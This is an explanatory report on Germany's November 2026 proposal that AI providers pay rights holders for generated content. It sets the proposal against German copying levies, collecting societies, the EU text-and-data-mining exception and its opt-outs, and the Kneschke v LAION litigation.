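# Germany's November 2026 proposal that AI providers pay rights holders for generated content

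## Copyright, AI training and AI output: the basic terms

In November 2026 the German government proposed that AI providers, the companies that offer generative AI models or services, pay when their systems generate texts, music or videos in the European Union that compete with human works. Collecting societies, which manage rights for many people at once, would pass the money to rights holders, meaning the authors, performers, publishers and record labels who own rights in such works. Only rights holders who let AI providers train on their works free of charge would receive a share. Those who object to training would go on negotiating their own licences. The proposal is part of Germany's reply to a European Commission consultation on copyright. The news agency dpa reported on it on 27 November, and the government had not published the reply, according to *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für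 KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Before Germany's proposal, the debate over AI and copyright was mostly about training, the process that sets a model's parameters using large amounts of data. Germany instead ties payment to output, which is whatever the system produces for a user. Such a payment does not fit easily into copyright law, because the law deals with copying and much AI output copies nothing that anyone owns.

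### What copyright protects

German copyright law protects personal intellectual creations in literature, science and art from the moment they exist, as the technology publisher heise (2024) explains. Unlike patents and trade marks, copyright requires no registration. It covers books, photographs, songs, films and computer programs.

Copyright gives authors control over their expression, such as the exact words of a text or a melody, but leaves the underlying ideas free for everyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), restated the rule in two disputes about furniture. A Swedish manufacturer had accused the retail group Mio of selling dining tables too much like its own, and the Swiss maker of a modular furniture system had accused the German online shop konektra of selling an identical one.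 The Court held that an object is a work if it reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. Someone infringes the copyright by recognisably reproducing those creative elements, and it is irrelevant whether the two objects make the same overall impression. According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a court may not presume that a choice was creative and must find and identify the creative choices in the object.

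This test does not cover style. The law firm De Bandt notes in its comment on the furniture judgment that following the same artistic trend as an earlier author is not infringement unless the newcomer reproduces specific, identifiable creative elements. Switzerland is not in the EU, but its Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei) gives much the same answer in its guidance on AI images and texts "in the style of" a known artist. It also warns that an output too close to a particular original probably infringes copyright, and that an imitation that leads people to attribute it to the artist may violate personality rights, which protect the person rather than the work.

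Related rights are separate from copyright and belong to people and firms who bring works to the public, often without having written them. A singer has a right in her performance, a record label in its recording, and a press publisher in the online use of its publications. Because these rights do not depend on creative choices, they can be broader than copyright in some ways and narrower in others. The German band Kraftwerk fought for decades over a drum loop of about two seconds that the producer Moses Pelham had copied from one of its records. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that the producer of a recording can object even to a very short sample, unless it is no longer recognisable to the ear. The Court issued a second ruling on that right in April 2026, which De Bandt also discusses. The right does not allow a label to object when a drummer plays a similar rhythm afresh in the studio,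 because nothing is copied from the recording.

### Permission or payment

Most of these rights are exclusive. A car maker that wants a pop song in its commercial has to ask the rights holder, who can refuse or name a price. In its statement to the Bundestag, the Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' groups, describes an exclusive right as the power to decide whether someone may use or change a work.

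A remuneration claim gives an author the right to be paid for a use but not to forbid it. In Germany, for example, someone who photocopies a magazine article for private use doesn't need the author's permission. A collecting society pays the author from a levy on copying machines. The author doesn't negotiate the amount or learn who copied what.

Whether an exclusive right or a remuneration claim is worth more depends largely on who holds it. Universal Music and Warner Music have the lawyers to enforce an exclusive right and catalogues large enough to make a deal worthwhile. Both have signed agreements with AI music services, Universal with Udio and Warner with Suno (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*). A freelance illustrator holds the same kind of right, but AI companies are unlikely to approach her for a licence, so she may earn nothing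 from it. A remuneration claim would pay her something, though she would not set the rate.

Under the German position, rights holders can either keep their say over training and earn money only through licences, or allow training for free and get a claim to remuneration for output. Cultural organisations had asked for more generous terms that would not make payment for output conditional on free training. The German Cultural Council (Deutscher Kulturrat) told the Commission that licences on fair terms should come first and that the Commission should also examine a statutory claim on output. The Initiative Urheberrecht wants AI providers to obtain consent before any training and to pay for output as well.

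### Where AI meets a protected work

To train a model on a song, an AI provider downloads the file, stores it in a dataset, converts it into numbers and runs it through the model, while software adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Some of these steps make copies, and the exclusive right covers copying. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice before its judges decide, took this view of language models in a Hungarian web publisher's case against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, establishes that training involves acts of reproduction before considering whether the text-and-data-mining exception covers them. That exception, from 2019, permits automated analysis of works under certain conditions.

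After training, the provider could delete every file and keep only the model, a very large set of numbers that nobody can open to read the songs. Yet with the right prompt, some models reproduce passages from their training material almost word for word. This is called memorisation, and it raises the question of whether the model itself is a copy. Szpunar discusses the trained model under a separate heading from the training. According to Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, a judge pressed Google on the point. Google's lawyer conceded that memorisation cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced the articles in dispute.

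Whether training leaves a copy of a work inside the model affects which country's law applies, because each country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country (territoriality). If a model trained in the United States contains such a copy, someone who stores that model on a server in Frankfurt may be making a copy in Germany. Otherwise, there may be little for European law to apply to until a user prompts the model.

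The furniture test also applies to output, where it depends on whether recognisable creative elements of a protected work appear in what the system has produced. They can appear through memorisation, or because a chatbot fetches web pages while it composes its answer. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, needs no training on those pages. The Hungarian case was largely about this technique. Szpunar advised that real-time retrieval and reuse of press articles can, in certain circumstances, infringe the press publishers' right, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Recognisable borrowing can also be lawful under the EU's exception for pastiche. *From Sampling to Generative AI* explains that the Court's second Kraftwerk ruling requires pastiche to involve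 an artistic or creative dialogue with an earlier work that people can recognise.

The law treats training, retention and output separately, but the evidence for all three tends to come from the output. A claimant who objects to training has to prove that her work was in the training data, and Cornelißen points out that she can usually do this only when the work is recognisable in what the system generates. Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the Hungarian judges' questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had used the publisher's articles for training. So a model that never produces anything recognisable is hard to challenge at any stage, however many protected works it was trained on.

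### A song that competes without copying

Suppose a songwriter in Leipzig has written a slow piano ballad about leaving a harbour town and recorded it with a small label. Advertisers occasionally license it for, say, €1,500. A travel agency that would otherwise have licensed it asks a music generator for a slow, wistful piano ballad about a harbour, sung by a woman. The agency gets a song with a different tune and different words, uses it in its commercial, and doesn't pay the €1,500 to license the original ballad.

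The songwriter, the label and the singer have no claim on the output. The new song shares its tempo, instrument, mood and subject with the old one, and nobody owns those. The songwriter owns her melody and lyrics, but neither appears in the new song. The label's right covers the sounds on its recording and the singer's right covers the performance, and the generated track contains no part of either.

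The songwriter might still have a claim over training. She would have to prove that the AI provider copied her ballad, show that European law applies where it did so, and overcome the text-and-data-mining exception. Even then, her claim would be for a copy on a server. It would be just as strong if the travel agency had never existed, which suggests that it fits her loss only loosely.

This may not be a gap in the law. A human composer who had heard her record and written the second song would owe her nothing either, and copyright was never meant to protect artists from rivals in the same genre. Creators answer that a human rival does not need copies of everyone's work to exist. The law professor Katharina de la Durantaye describes their fear that companies are using their works to build applications that will replace them. She argues that a levy would return part of the profit from generative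 AI to artists. That argument seems to support sharing revenue more than it supports the claim that the travel agency's song wronged anybody. A remuneration claim, which would entitle artists to payment but not let them forbid the use, suits the argument better than an exclusive right.

The German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, drew that conclusion in a speech on 9 November 2026. In remarks that Cornelißen quotes, she said the payment should apply at the point where AI generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". The songwriter in Leipzig would no longer have to identify her ballad in the new one. She would receive a share of a common fund rather than recover her €1,500, and only if she had let AI providers train on her songs without payment.

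### How such an idea becomes law

Germany cannot introduce an EU-wide payment by itself. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose EU legislation, so governments that want a new rule have to press the Commission to draft one. At a meeting of culture and media ministers in Brussels on 20 November 2026, Germany and 14 other member states, including France, Poland and Spain, asked for a legislative proposal on copyright and AI as soon as possible (Hesse, 2026, *KI und Urheberrecht*).

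A proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 governments. Each can amend it, and it becomes law only when both adopt the same text. Adoption in the Council normally requires the votes of at least 15 states that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Fifteen governments have now asked for a draft law on AI and copyright, which is encouraging for Germany but does not mean they would vote for this particular payment.

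Before all of this, the Commission holds a consultation, collecting views from governments, companies, associations and citizens while it decides what to draft. A submission can present a worked-out idea to the officials who will write the text, and it gives other governments a fair idea of what Germany will argue for in the Council. It does not bind anyone, including the German government, and creates no claim to payment. It can also leave hard questions for later. UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Urheberrecht* reports that when the news agency dts asked the Justice Ministry how it meant to enforce the payment against AI providers from China, a spokesman left that open and referred to consultations at EU level.

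By late November 2026 the Commission had closed its consultation without presenting a draft. Cornelißen reports that the Commission's work programme includes a package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027, and that nobody yet knows whether it will contain the German proposal. If the package takes the form of a directive, as most EU copyright law does, each member state must write it into national law before anyone can rely on it in full. The Commission proposed the last big copyright directive in September 2016, Parliament and Council adopted it in April 2019, and member states had until June 2021 to implement it. At the same pace, a directive proposed in spring 2027 would reach German law around the beginning of 2032.

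## Copying levies and collecting societies before generative AI, 1965 to 2019

Germany's levy on copying equipment dates from 1965 and pays authors for private copies. It is the closest precedent for the government's AI proposal. The levy covers copies of songs, films and magazine articles, as long as the source is not obviously illegal.

### Why equipment makers pay

In the early 1950s tape recorders reached German homes, and people began to record music from the radio. GEMA, the collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, objected, and in 1955 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest civil court, ruled that home taping needed permission. GEMA did not know which households were taping music, so it wanted dealers to record buyers' names from their identity cards. In 1964 the BGH refused to require this, because GEMA could not have enforced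 its right without intruding into private homes.

Parliament ended the stalemate with the Copyright Act of 1965, which allowed private copying and gave authors a claim for payment against the makers of tape recorders, capped at 5 per cent of what the makers earned from selling them. Nobody could collect from individual consumers at the time, so the law attached the payment to the sale of a device. Bitkom (2019), the German digital industry association, which represents companies that pay the levy, gives much the same explanation.

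Bitkom says the levy system was manageable while it covered only tape recorders. In 1985 Parliament extended it to blank cassettes and photocopiers, and made copy shops and universities pay for running large copiers. The levy has since expanded to hard drives, printers, memory sticks and blank DVDs, according to a paper for the Verbraucherschutzministerkonferenz, the conference of German consumer protection ministers. Manufacturers, importers and dealers can all be liable for it.

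Under a 2001 EU directive, member states may allow private copying only if they ensure that rights holders receive fair compensation, which the Court of Justice ties to the harm the copying causes. This limits how far the levy can serve as a model for AI. Saving a film on a hard drive creates a copy, even if such copies are hard to count. The generated ballad in the Leipzig example contains no such copy, so a payment for it would need a different justification, even if the money were collected and distributed in the same way.

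### From a hard drive to a songwriter

The tariff for an external hard drive has been €4.44 since July 2017. A company that imports 10,000 drives for private customers owes €44,400, even if no buyer ever saves a song. The courts look at how people ordinarily use a type of device. The Munich Higher Regional Court applied this test in *Urheberrechtliche Vergütungspflicht für Smartwatches* (2025) and held that smartwatches fall under the levy, even though people use them with phones, for which makers already pay.

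The importer pays ZPÜ (Zentralstelle für private Überspielungsrechte), a joint collection body that belongs to nine collecting societies. Only collecting societies can make this claim, so the songwriter cannot bill the importer herself. ZPÜ needs a company's sales figures to work out what the company owes. For games consoles, it asked manufacturers and importers how many they had sold in Germany from 2022 to 2024. Dealers also had to name their suppliers, and companies that had sold none had to report that.

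The Court of Justice held in its 2010 *Padawan* ruling that states may not charge the levy indiscriminately on equipment that businesses buy for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. According to ZPÜ, the contracts and tariff for mobile phones therefore set separate rates for consumer and business phones from 2010. Exporters and business customers can also claim refunds, but according to Bitkom's *BMJV-Forschungsvorhaben*, many never do because the procedure is so complicated and expensive.

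ZPÜ deducts its administrative costs and divides the rest among the nine societies under its own distribution plans. GEMA receives a share for music, VG Wort for texts, VG Bild-Kunst for images, and GVL for performers and record labels. ZPÜ allots this money only to the societies, so authors have received nothing at this stage.

The songwriter's share goes to GEMA. GEMA's *Auf einen Blick* gives its income for 2025 as €1,337.7 million and its costs as €188.2 million, or 14.1 per cent of income, which left €1,149.4 million to distribute to rights holders. That cost rate is an average over all GEMA's business, and ZPÜ deducts its own costs from the levy money before GEMA receives it. Remuneration claims, the category that includes private copying, brought in €53.5 million, down from €58.6 million in 2024. They made up 4 per cent of GEMA's income, compared with almost 40 per cent for live performance.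 VG Wort depends much more heavily than GEMA does on statutory payments such as copying levies and library royalties.

GEMA cannot know which songs people have saved on their hard drives, so it relies on a survey for ZPÜ that asks people what they copy and how. It matches the kinds of copying in the survey to its own categories of music use and weights the results by product (GEMA, 2023). The songwriter's payment therefore depends on statistics about copying in general and on how her songs do in those categories. If nobody plays her ballad, she is unlikely to get much, even if a few fans have copied it many times.

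VG Wort estimates the copying of online texts differently, using the number of visits. A journalist can place an invisible counter in an article, and she receives a payment if the text is long enough and attracts enough visits in a year. Any payment for AI output would also need an indirect measure, because nobody can trace a generated song back to the works that contributed to it the way a radio station can list what it has played.

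### The rules for collecting societies

A collecting society usually has a monopoly in its field, so songwriters have hardly anywhere else to take their rights, and importers cannot get permission to copy more cheaply elsewhere. The law therefore restrains the societies in their dealings with both rights holders and those who pay.

The EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management (2014/26/EU) mainly protects the people whose rights a society manages. Members decide in a general assembly on the principles for distributing money and deducting costs. Deductions must be reasonable, and a society normally has to pay out within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money. It must also publish an annual transparency report.

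Germany put these rules into its Collecting Societies Act (Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetz) of 2016 and kept some older duties. A society must manage authors' rights when they ask and license those rights to users, both on reasonable terms. It must have a distribution plan with fixed rules that prevent arbitrary payments. The German Patent and Trade Mark Office supervises the societies.

The Act also regulates how a society sets tariffs for devices. The society can base a tariff on a framework contract negotiated with an industry association. Otherwise it has to wait for an empirical study of how people use the device, which the arbitration board at the Patent and Trade Mark Office organises. A dispute over the levy must go to the same board before it can go to court. The board proposes a settlement, which becomes binding if neither side objects. If either side objects, the case goes to the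 Munich Higher Regional Court and possibly to the BGH, and either court can refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Parliament hoped the 2016 Act would speed up this procedure. The Justice Ministry has been consulting on whether it did and whether the Act has met the directive's aims, according to Bitkom's *Evaluierung des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetzes* (2026).

### Who gets the publisher's half

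In 2015 a Belgian dispute over printers cast doubt on how Germany distributed its copying levies. The Belgian collecting society Reprobel had asked Hewlett-Packard for €49.20 for each multifunction printer. In November the Court of Justice held, among other things, that Belgium could not give half of such levies to publishers if publishers had no duty to let authors benefit, even indirectly. Fair compensation belongs to those whose right to control copying is restricted by a copyright exception. The 2001 directive gives that right to authors, performers, broadcasters and the producers of recordings and films, but not to book publishers.

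VG Wort had been paying publishers a flat share for decades, generally up to half. Martin Vogel, an academic author, had sued it over this, and in April 2016 the BGH ruled in his favour. The court reasoned that a collecting society holds money in trust for rights holders, and that a publisher could claim a share only if authors had validly assigned their claims to it. VG Wort had to ask publishers to return several years of payments, and small publishers warned that the repayments could ruin them. In November 2016 a Berlin appeal court ruled against GEMA on similar grounds over its payments to music publishers.

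Germany took five years to restore publishers' share of the levies. In December 2016 parliament allowed authors to agree, after publication, that their publisher should receive part of the money. The EU copyright directive of 2019 then let member states give publishers a share by law, and Germany did so in 2021. Authors now receive at least two thirds unless the collecting society sets a different split.

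Publishers had argued throughout that they invest in books and lose sales when people copy them. That may well be true, but the argument did not help them while the law gave them no claim of their own. A law on AI output that promised money to "rights holders" without setting the shares for authors, publishers and labels would invite the same dispute, probably over larger sums.

### Ten years to price a hard drive

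Until the end of 2007, the Copyright Act fixed the levy amounts for devices. From 2008, the collecting societies and the industry had to work them out, starting from how much people actually use each type of device for copying. The levy also has to be in reasonable proportion to the price of the device.

Agreeing on the levy for hard drives took a decade. The arbitration board had the drives' use investigated in 2016, and in June 2018 ZPÜ, VG Wort and VG Bild-Kunst signed a framework contract with an industry association that applied retroactively from 1 January 2008. By then manufacturers had sold millions of drives without knowing the final levy, and they could not recover the difference from their customers. Authors had waited ten years to be paid for the copies made on those drives.

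Late settlements also distort the societies' accounts. BVMI, the German record industry's association, expected GVL's income to fall in 2025 because the previous year included a one-off back payment for private copying. Levies on games consoles may also be settled late. ZPÜ has asked for sales figures back to 2022 but cannot publish a tariff until it has a contract or a study. The market for AI services changes much faster than the market for hard drives, and some providers that owe money for 2028 might no longer exist if a tariff were not set until 2038.

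The list of companies that must pay the levy has also failed to cover some new products and sales channels. In 2022 the BGH held that an online marketplace that only connects buyers and sellers owes no levy on the devices they trade. Bitkom complains that cheap memory sticks and cards now reach German customers directly from outside the EU, often without anyone paying the levy, while law-abiding firms in Germany bear the cost. This suggests that collecting from AI providers in China could also be difficult.

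The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that private copies saved to the cloud require compensation, but it left the method to member states. In July 2025 the BGH decided that German law does not oblige cloud providers to pay, because they do not make, import or sell storage devices. Device makers also refuse to pay for these copies, and according to the Deutscher Kulturrat's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrates zur Studie des BMJV* (2026), rights holders in Germany have so far received nothing for them.

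### The DIW Econ study

The Justice Ministry commissioned the consultancy DIW Econ to review the system, which resulted in the 693-page study *Angemessene Vergütung insbesondere im Bereich Streaming und Plattform-Ökonomie* (2025). According to the Bundesregierung's *Transparenz und faire Vergütung im Musikstreaming-Markt* (2025), the economist Christian Handke and the law professors Alexander Peukert and Martin Senftleben led the research, which did not cover music streaming.

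In a passage that Bitkom quotes, DIW Econ concludes that the method introduced in 2008, which attempted to derive levies from comparable licence fees, has "practically failed". Either nobody had measured how people used a device, or there were no comparable licence fees to apply. DIW Econ also calls it a fundamental problem that nobody knows whether most of today's digital uses count as private copies. Even a perfect survey of copying would not establish what each copy is worth.

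Changes in how people copy mean that a lot of money depends on how this uncertainty is resolved. In figures GEMA published in 2023, conventional copying fell from 66 per cent of all copying on phones and tablets in 2015 to 16 per cent in 2021, while saving and recording streams rose from 8 to 42 per cent. Much of that may be songs that subscribers download within a streaming app and can play only there. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice in October 2025 that such downloads are not private copies, because the streaming service supplies them under licence. He warned against extending the levy to replace ordinary contracts merely because authors think those contracts pay too little. If the Court agreed, a large part of the copying in ZPÜ's survey could drop out of the calculation.

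This may also explain part of a dispute over whether private copying is dying out. Bitkom cites Finnish government surveys in which private copies fell from 725 million in 2013 to 194 million in 2025, and it regards ZPÜ's rising figures as wrong. Surveys that define a copy differently can easily show opposite trends. DIW Econ found no general decline in levy income across Europe. Bitkom replies that income in Germany has held steady because the framework contracts have stayed in force for about ten years. The objection is fair, because steady payments under an old contract are weak evidence of how much people copy today.

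Despite these faults, DIW Econ advised against replacing the system. It considered but rejected funding the payments from taxes, charging every household a "culture contribution", and making publishers and producers pay through the price of their works. It thought a fundamental change would make sense only if the government wanted authors to receive substantially more or less money overall, because otherwise the cost and legal uncertainty would outweigh the gains. It proposed smaller changes, such as a clearer ceiling of perhaps 5 per cent of a device's price, and test cases to settle disputed points of law for everyone at once.

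Bitkom wants the government to reconsider taxes or a household charge. It argues that device makers are bystanders who pay for what their customers do, and that the paperwork can cost more than the levy. It cites a 2022 Austrian study that found companies spent an average of about €11 per transaction, when the levy on a mobile phone was €2.50. If one transaction covers a whole shipment, the cost per phone is lower. Importers still have to spend money on counting and reporting their devices, and GEMA's 14.1 per cent does not include that spending.

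The Deutscher Kulturrat criticised gaps in the study in January 2026 but welcomed the fact that it did not propose replacing the levy. It wants to extend the system, probably by charging cloud providers, and opposes the price-linked ceiling because authors already lose money under the existing limit. It suggests adding a second chamber to the arbitration board to shorten the delays, and keeping the last agreed rates in force after a contract ends so that income does not collapse during negotiations. Bitkom could accept a second chamber if the caseload grew, so the chamber is one of the few ideas that might satisfy both sides.

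Film directors, cinematographers, editors and designers took a similar position in the Urheberallianz's *Stellungnahme Urheber im Bereich Film zur DIW Econ-Studie im Auftrag des BMJV* (2026). They described private copying as an established and secure way for authors to share in the proceeds, supported the Kulturrat's plan for the cloud, and asked for a direct claim to payment for AI uses in addition to licences.

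The photographers' association FREELENS also favors caution in changing the existing levies, but it does not want the same approach applied to AI training. It argues that money cannot make up for the loss if AI destroys the market for human photographs and leaves photographers with nothing to license. It wants AI providers to ask for consent before training, and it faults DIW Econ for treating training as a form of text and data mining, which the law allows unless a rights holder objects.

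## The text-and-data-mining exception and its opt-out, 2019 to 2025

The exception behind FREELENS's complaint dates from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. According to the law firm REVERA, nearly all developers of generative AI in the EU rely on it as their legal basis.

### Two exceptions and no payment

*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines text and data mining (TDM) as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. A linguist who counts how often newspapers use a word is mining text, as is a bank that scans company reports for signs of trouble. Both normally have to copy the texts first, so they need an exception to copyright.

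Article 3 of the directive covers scientific research. Universities, non-profit research institutes, libraries and museums may mine any work they can lawfully access, and rights holders cannot opt out, even by contract. A research organisation may work with a company, but it does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and could get preferential access to its results. The German version, section 60d of the Copyright Act, also covers individual researchers with non-commercial aims.

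Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that mine for profit. Germany implemented it as section 44b. The miner must have lawful access to the work, and the rights holder must not have reserved the right to mine it. The miner may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, after which German law requires the miner to delete them.

Anything a rights holder has put on the open web counts as lawfully accessible, as does a paywalled journal article for a subscriber. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar would rule out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and any bypassing of technical protection. If the songwriter in Leipzig puts her ballad on her own website for anyone to hear, AI providers can copy it under Article 4 unless she objects.

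The directive is not entirely clear about how a rights holder must object. Article 4 requires an express reservation "in an appropriate manner" and gives machine-readable means as an example for online content. Recital 18, in the directive's explanatory preamble, accepts only machine-readable means for such content, but it counts a website's terms and conditions among them, although these are usually written for people to read. Germany adopted the stricter version in section 44b, under which a reservation for an online work is effective only in machine-readable form. For a printed book, a declaration or a contract can be enough.

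Neither exception requires payment to rights holders. Recital 17 states that member states should not provide for compensation for research mining because the harm to rights holders would be minimal. Germany had required payment for such mining since 2018 and dropped the requirement in 2021. The recital also rules out compensation for mining by commercial companies, without explaining why. The most likely explanation is the opt-out, since an author who can refuse seems to need no compensation, but this reasoning holds only if authors can refuse in practice.

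### Whether lawmakers meant generative AI

The parameters of a trained language model capture statistical correlations between words. The German internet industry association eco argues in its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026) that lawmakers deliberately made the definition of text and data mining technology-neutral so that it would cover later developments, including generative AI.

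*Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), by the authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht, takes the opposite view. It argues that generating new content from other people's works is a different purpose from finding patterns in them, and that training leads to a product whose output competes with those works. It cites a 2024 legal opinion by the law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober, who argue that generative models absorb the expression in a text as well as information about it.

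The wording of the definition supports eco more. It doesn't limit what someone may do with the information afterwards, and a model that can write German prose has certainly learned patterns. But the definition also includes the aim of the analysis, and it is hard to describe a company building a music generator as trying to find things out about songs.

The legislative history offers both sides little evidence about whether lawmakers meant the general exception to cover generative AI. The Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the research exception, and negotiators later added the general one to give private companies more legal certainty. Recital 18 mentions government services, business decisions and the development of new applications or technologies. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a passable paragraph, two months before the directive was adopted. Opponents of applying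 the exception to generative AI infer that lawmakers cannot have meant to allow a use they did not foresee, but lawmakers write general rules partly to cover such uses.

Two later laws support the broad reading. When Germany implemented the directive in 2021, the government described mining as important for machine learning, and a Hamburg appeal court later relied on that intention. The EU's AI Act of 2024 then required AI providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would be odd if the article did not cover training. This requirement is the best evidence for eco's position, although it shows what lawmakers assumed in 2024 rather than what they intended in 2019.

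Critics also invoke the three-step test, which applies to all EU copyright exceptions. An exception must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. Applying the exception to a music generator that takes commissions away from songwriters arguably fails the second and third steps. Szpunar considered all three steps and concluded that they did not call for a narrower interpretation of the exception.

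In July 2025, Verfassungsblog (2025) described the debate as one over whether the exceptions apply to generative AI at all. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar said in November 2026 that Article 4 generally permits the training of large language models. His views do not bind the Court, and he warned that some of those on training were provisional. A year earlier, in GEMA's case against OpenAI, a Munich court had set the exception's limits differently.

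### Ways of opting out

The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers should not visit. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages automatically. Website operators usually address them by name in the file, so they can miss crawlers they have never heard of. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected news publishers' opt-out against a media-monitoring company because their files excluded certain AI crawlers but not that company's. The file also doesn't block crawlers, so one can read it and copy the page anyway.

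According to eco, robots.txt is an established standard that gives rights holders effective control. Initiative Urheberrecht replies that not all crawlers recognise it or apply it correctly, and that some probably ignore it. The initiative adds that two years of European discussions have not produced a binding list of opt-out methods.

The large AI providers have only recently agreed on a common signal. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley proposed a robots.txt entry that applies to AI training in general instead of to one company's crawler. Kelley works for Anthropic and submitted the draft on 30 October 2026, according to Sasson (2026) in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. A site operator could use the entry to exclude everything but the press kit from training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the same day to follow it, but none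 has done so yet. Existing robots.txt rules do not count as the new signal, so operators have to add it themselves.

OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and aims to introduce the opt-out signal "in the coming months" (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers still depend on the companies to honour it. In the EU, compliance is somewhat less voluntary, because a company that copies a work despite a valid opt-out loses the protection of Article 4. The signal applies only to training, so it does not stop a chatbot from fetching an article to answer a question.

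A photographer can also write a reservation into an image file's metadata, so that it travels with the picture from site to site. But many platforms strip metadata when someone uploads a file, and the copy a crawler finds there has no reservation.

The easiest way for rights holders to opt out is to add a sentence to their terms of use. One of the main questions in the first German case about building a dataset for AI training was whether a crawler must be able to interpret that sentence for the opt-out to be valid.

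### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke is a German photographer who sells pictures through a stock agency. In the second half of 2021, LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, downloaded the agency's preview of one of his photographs. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

The BGH described LAION's method in a press release translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). LAION started with an American dataset of web addresses and image descriptions. It downloaded the images, used software to compare each one with its description, and discarded the pairs that did not match well enough. It recorded the remaining addresses and descriptions, but not the images themselves, in a new dataset of 5.85 billion pairs, which it published free of charge. Developers used parts of the dataset to train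 image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

Kneschke asked the courts to prohibit the copying of his photograph. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*, LAION argued in its defence that the copy was temporary, that it served text and data mining, and that the photographer had implicitly consented.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION had copied the photograph but could rely on section 60d, the research exception. It left open whether section 44b also applied. In passing, the judges suggested that a notice in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, because AI had become good at reading such notices.

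On 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal and applied both exceptions. It reasoned that comparing a picture with its description produces information about whether the two match. The mining was therefore complete before anyone trained a model, so the court did not need to decide whether training was also mining. The judges still addressed the question and, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, thought that excluding AI training from the mining rules would contradict the aim of enabling machine learning.

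The court rejected the opt-out because of its form. According to its press release, the court treated the agency's notice as Kneschke's own because he sold his pictures through the agency. But the notice was in ordinary language, and he had not shown that software could recognise and process it in 2021. The notice also did not mention text and data mining, so software would have had to infer from the general ban on bots that mining was forbidden.

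The same sentence might be valid today because language models can now read terms of use. KIberblick reports that Szpunar would accept a reservation in them if current crawlers reliably understand it. An author's protection could then depend on when a crawler visited the page, which she usually cannot know. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* contrasts the Hamburg and Amsterdam rulings, one treating an opt-out as a declaration to people and the other as an instruction to machines, and finds support for both views in Article 4.

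On the research exception, the appeal judges held that building the dataset was a methodical and verifiable step towards new knowledge. Companies could use the dataset, but so could everyone else, and no company controlled LAION. Initiative Urheberrecht objects that AI providers can now leave data collection to a nominally non-commercial body and still benefit from research privileges. That worry is reasonable but goes too far for this dataset, because LAION published only links. A company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own legal basis for those copies.

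The BGH heard the case on 3 September 2026. Presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining requires large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of data mining. Kneschke's argument seems weak because LAION repeated that comparison billions of times.

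A week later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the BGH was poised to refer questions about mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research to the Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) dates the BGH's decision to 17 December 2026. A referral would probably delay the final answer until 2028 or later. The Hungarian case against Google, referred in April 2025, had reached only the Advocate General's opinion 19 months later.

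### Copies elsewhere and models already trained

Suppose the songwriter in Leipzig adds a valid opt-out to her own website. Her ballad is also on a streaming service and in a fan's holiday video, and its words are on a lyrics site. She cannot edit those sites' robots.txt files. Article 4 refers to rights holders reserving the use of works, which suggests that one valid reservation should cover every copy, but a crawler on the lyrics site would find no notice of her objection there.

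Initiative Urheberrecht points out that authors and performers typically don't publish their works themselves, so someone else controls most of the places where an opt-out would have to appear. The Hamburg appeal ruling helps an author only if their agency or label has opted out properly.

An opt-out also comes too late for existing models. Section 44b took effect in June 2021, and few songwriters are likely to have heard of AI training before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A provider that lawfully copied the ballad before she objected does not have to withdraw its model. Initiative Urheberrecht says such models, and others built from them, cannot be recalled or made to unlearn her work.

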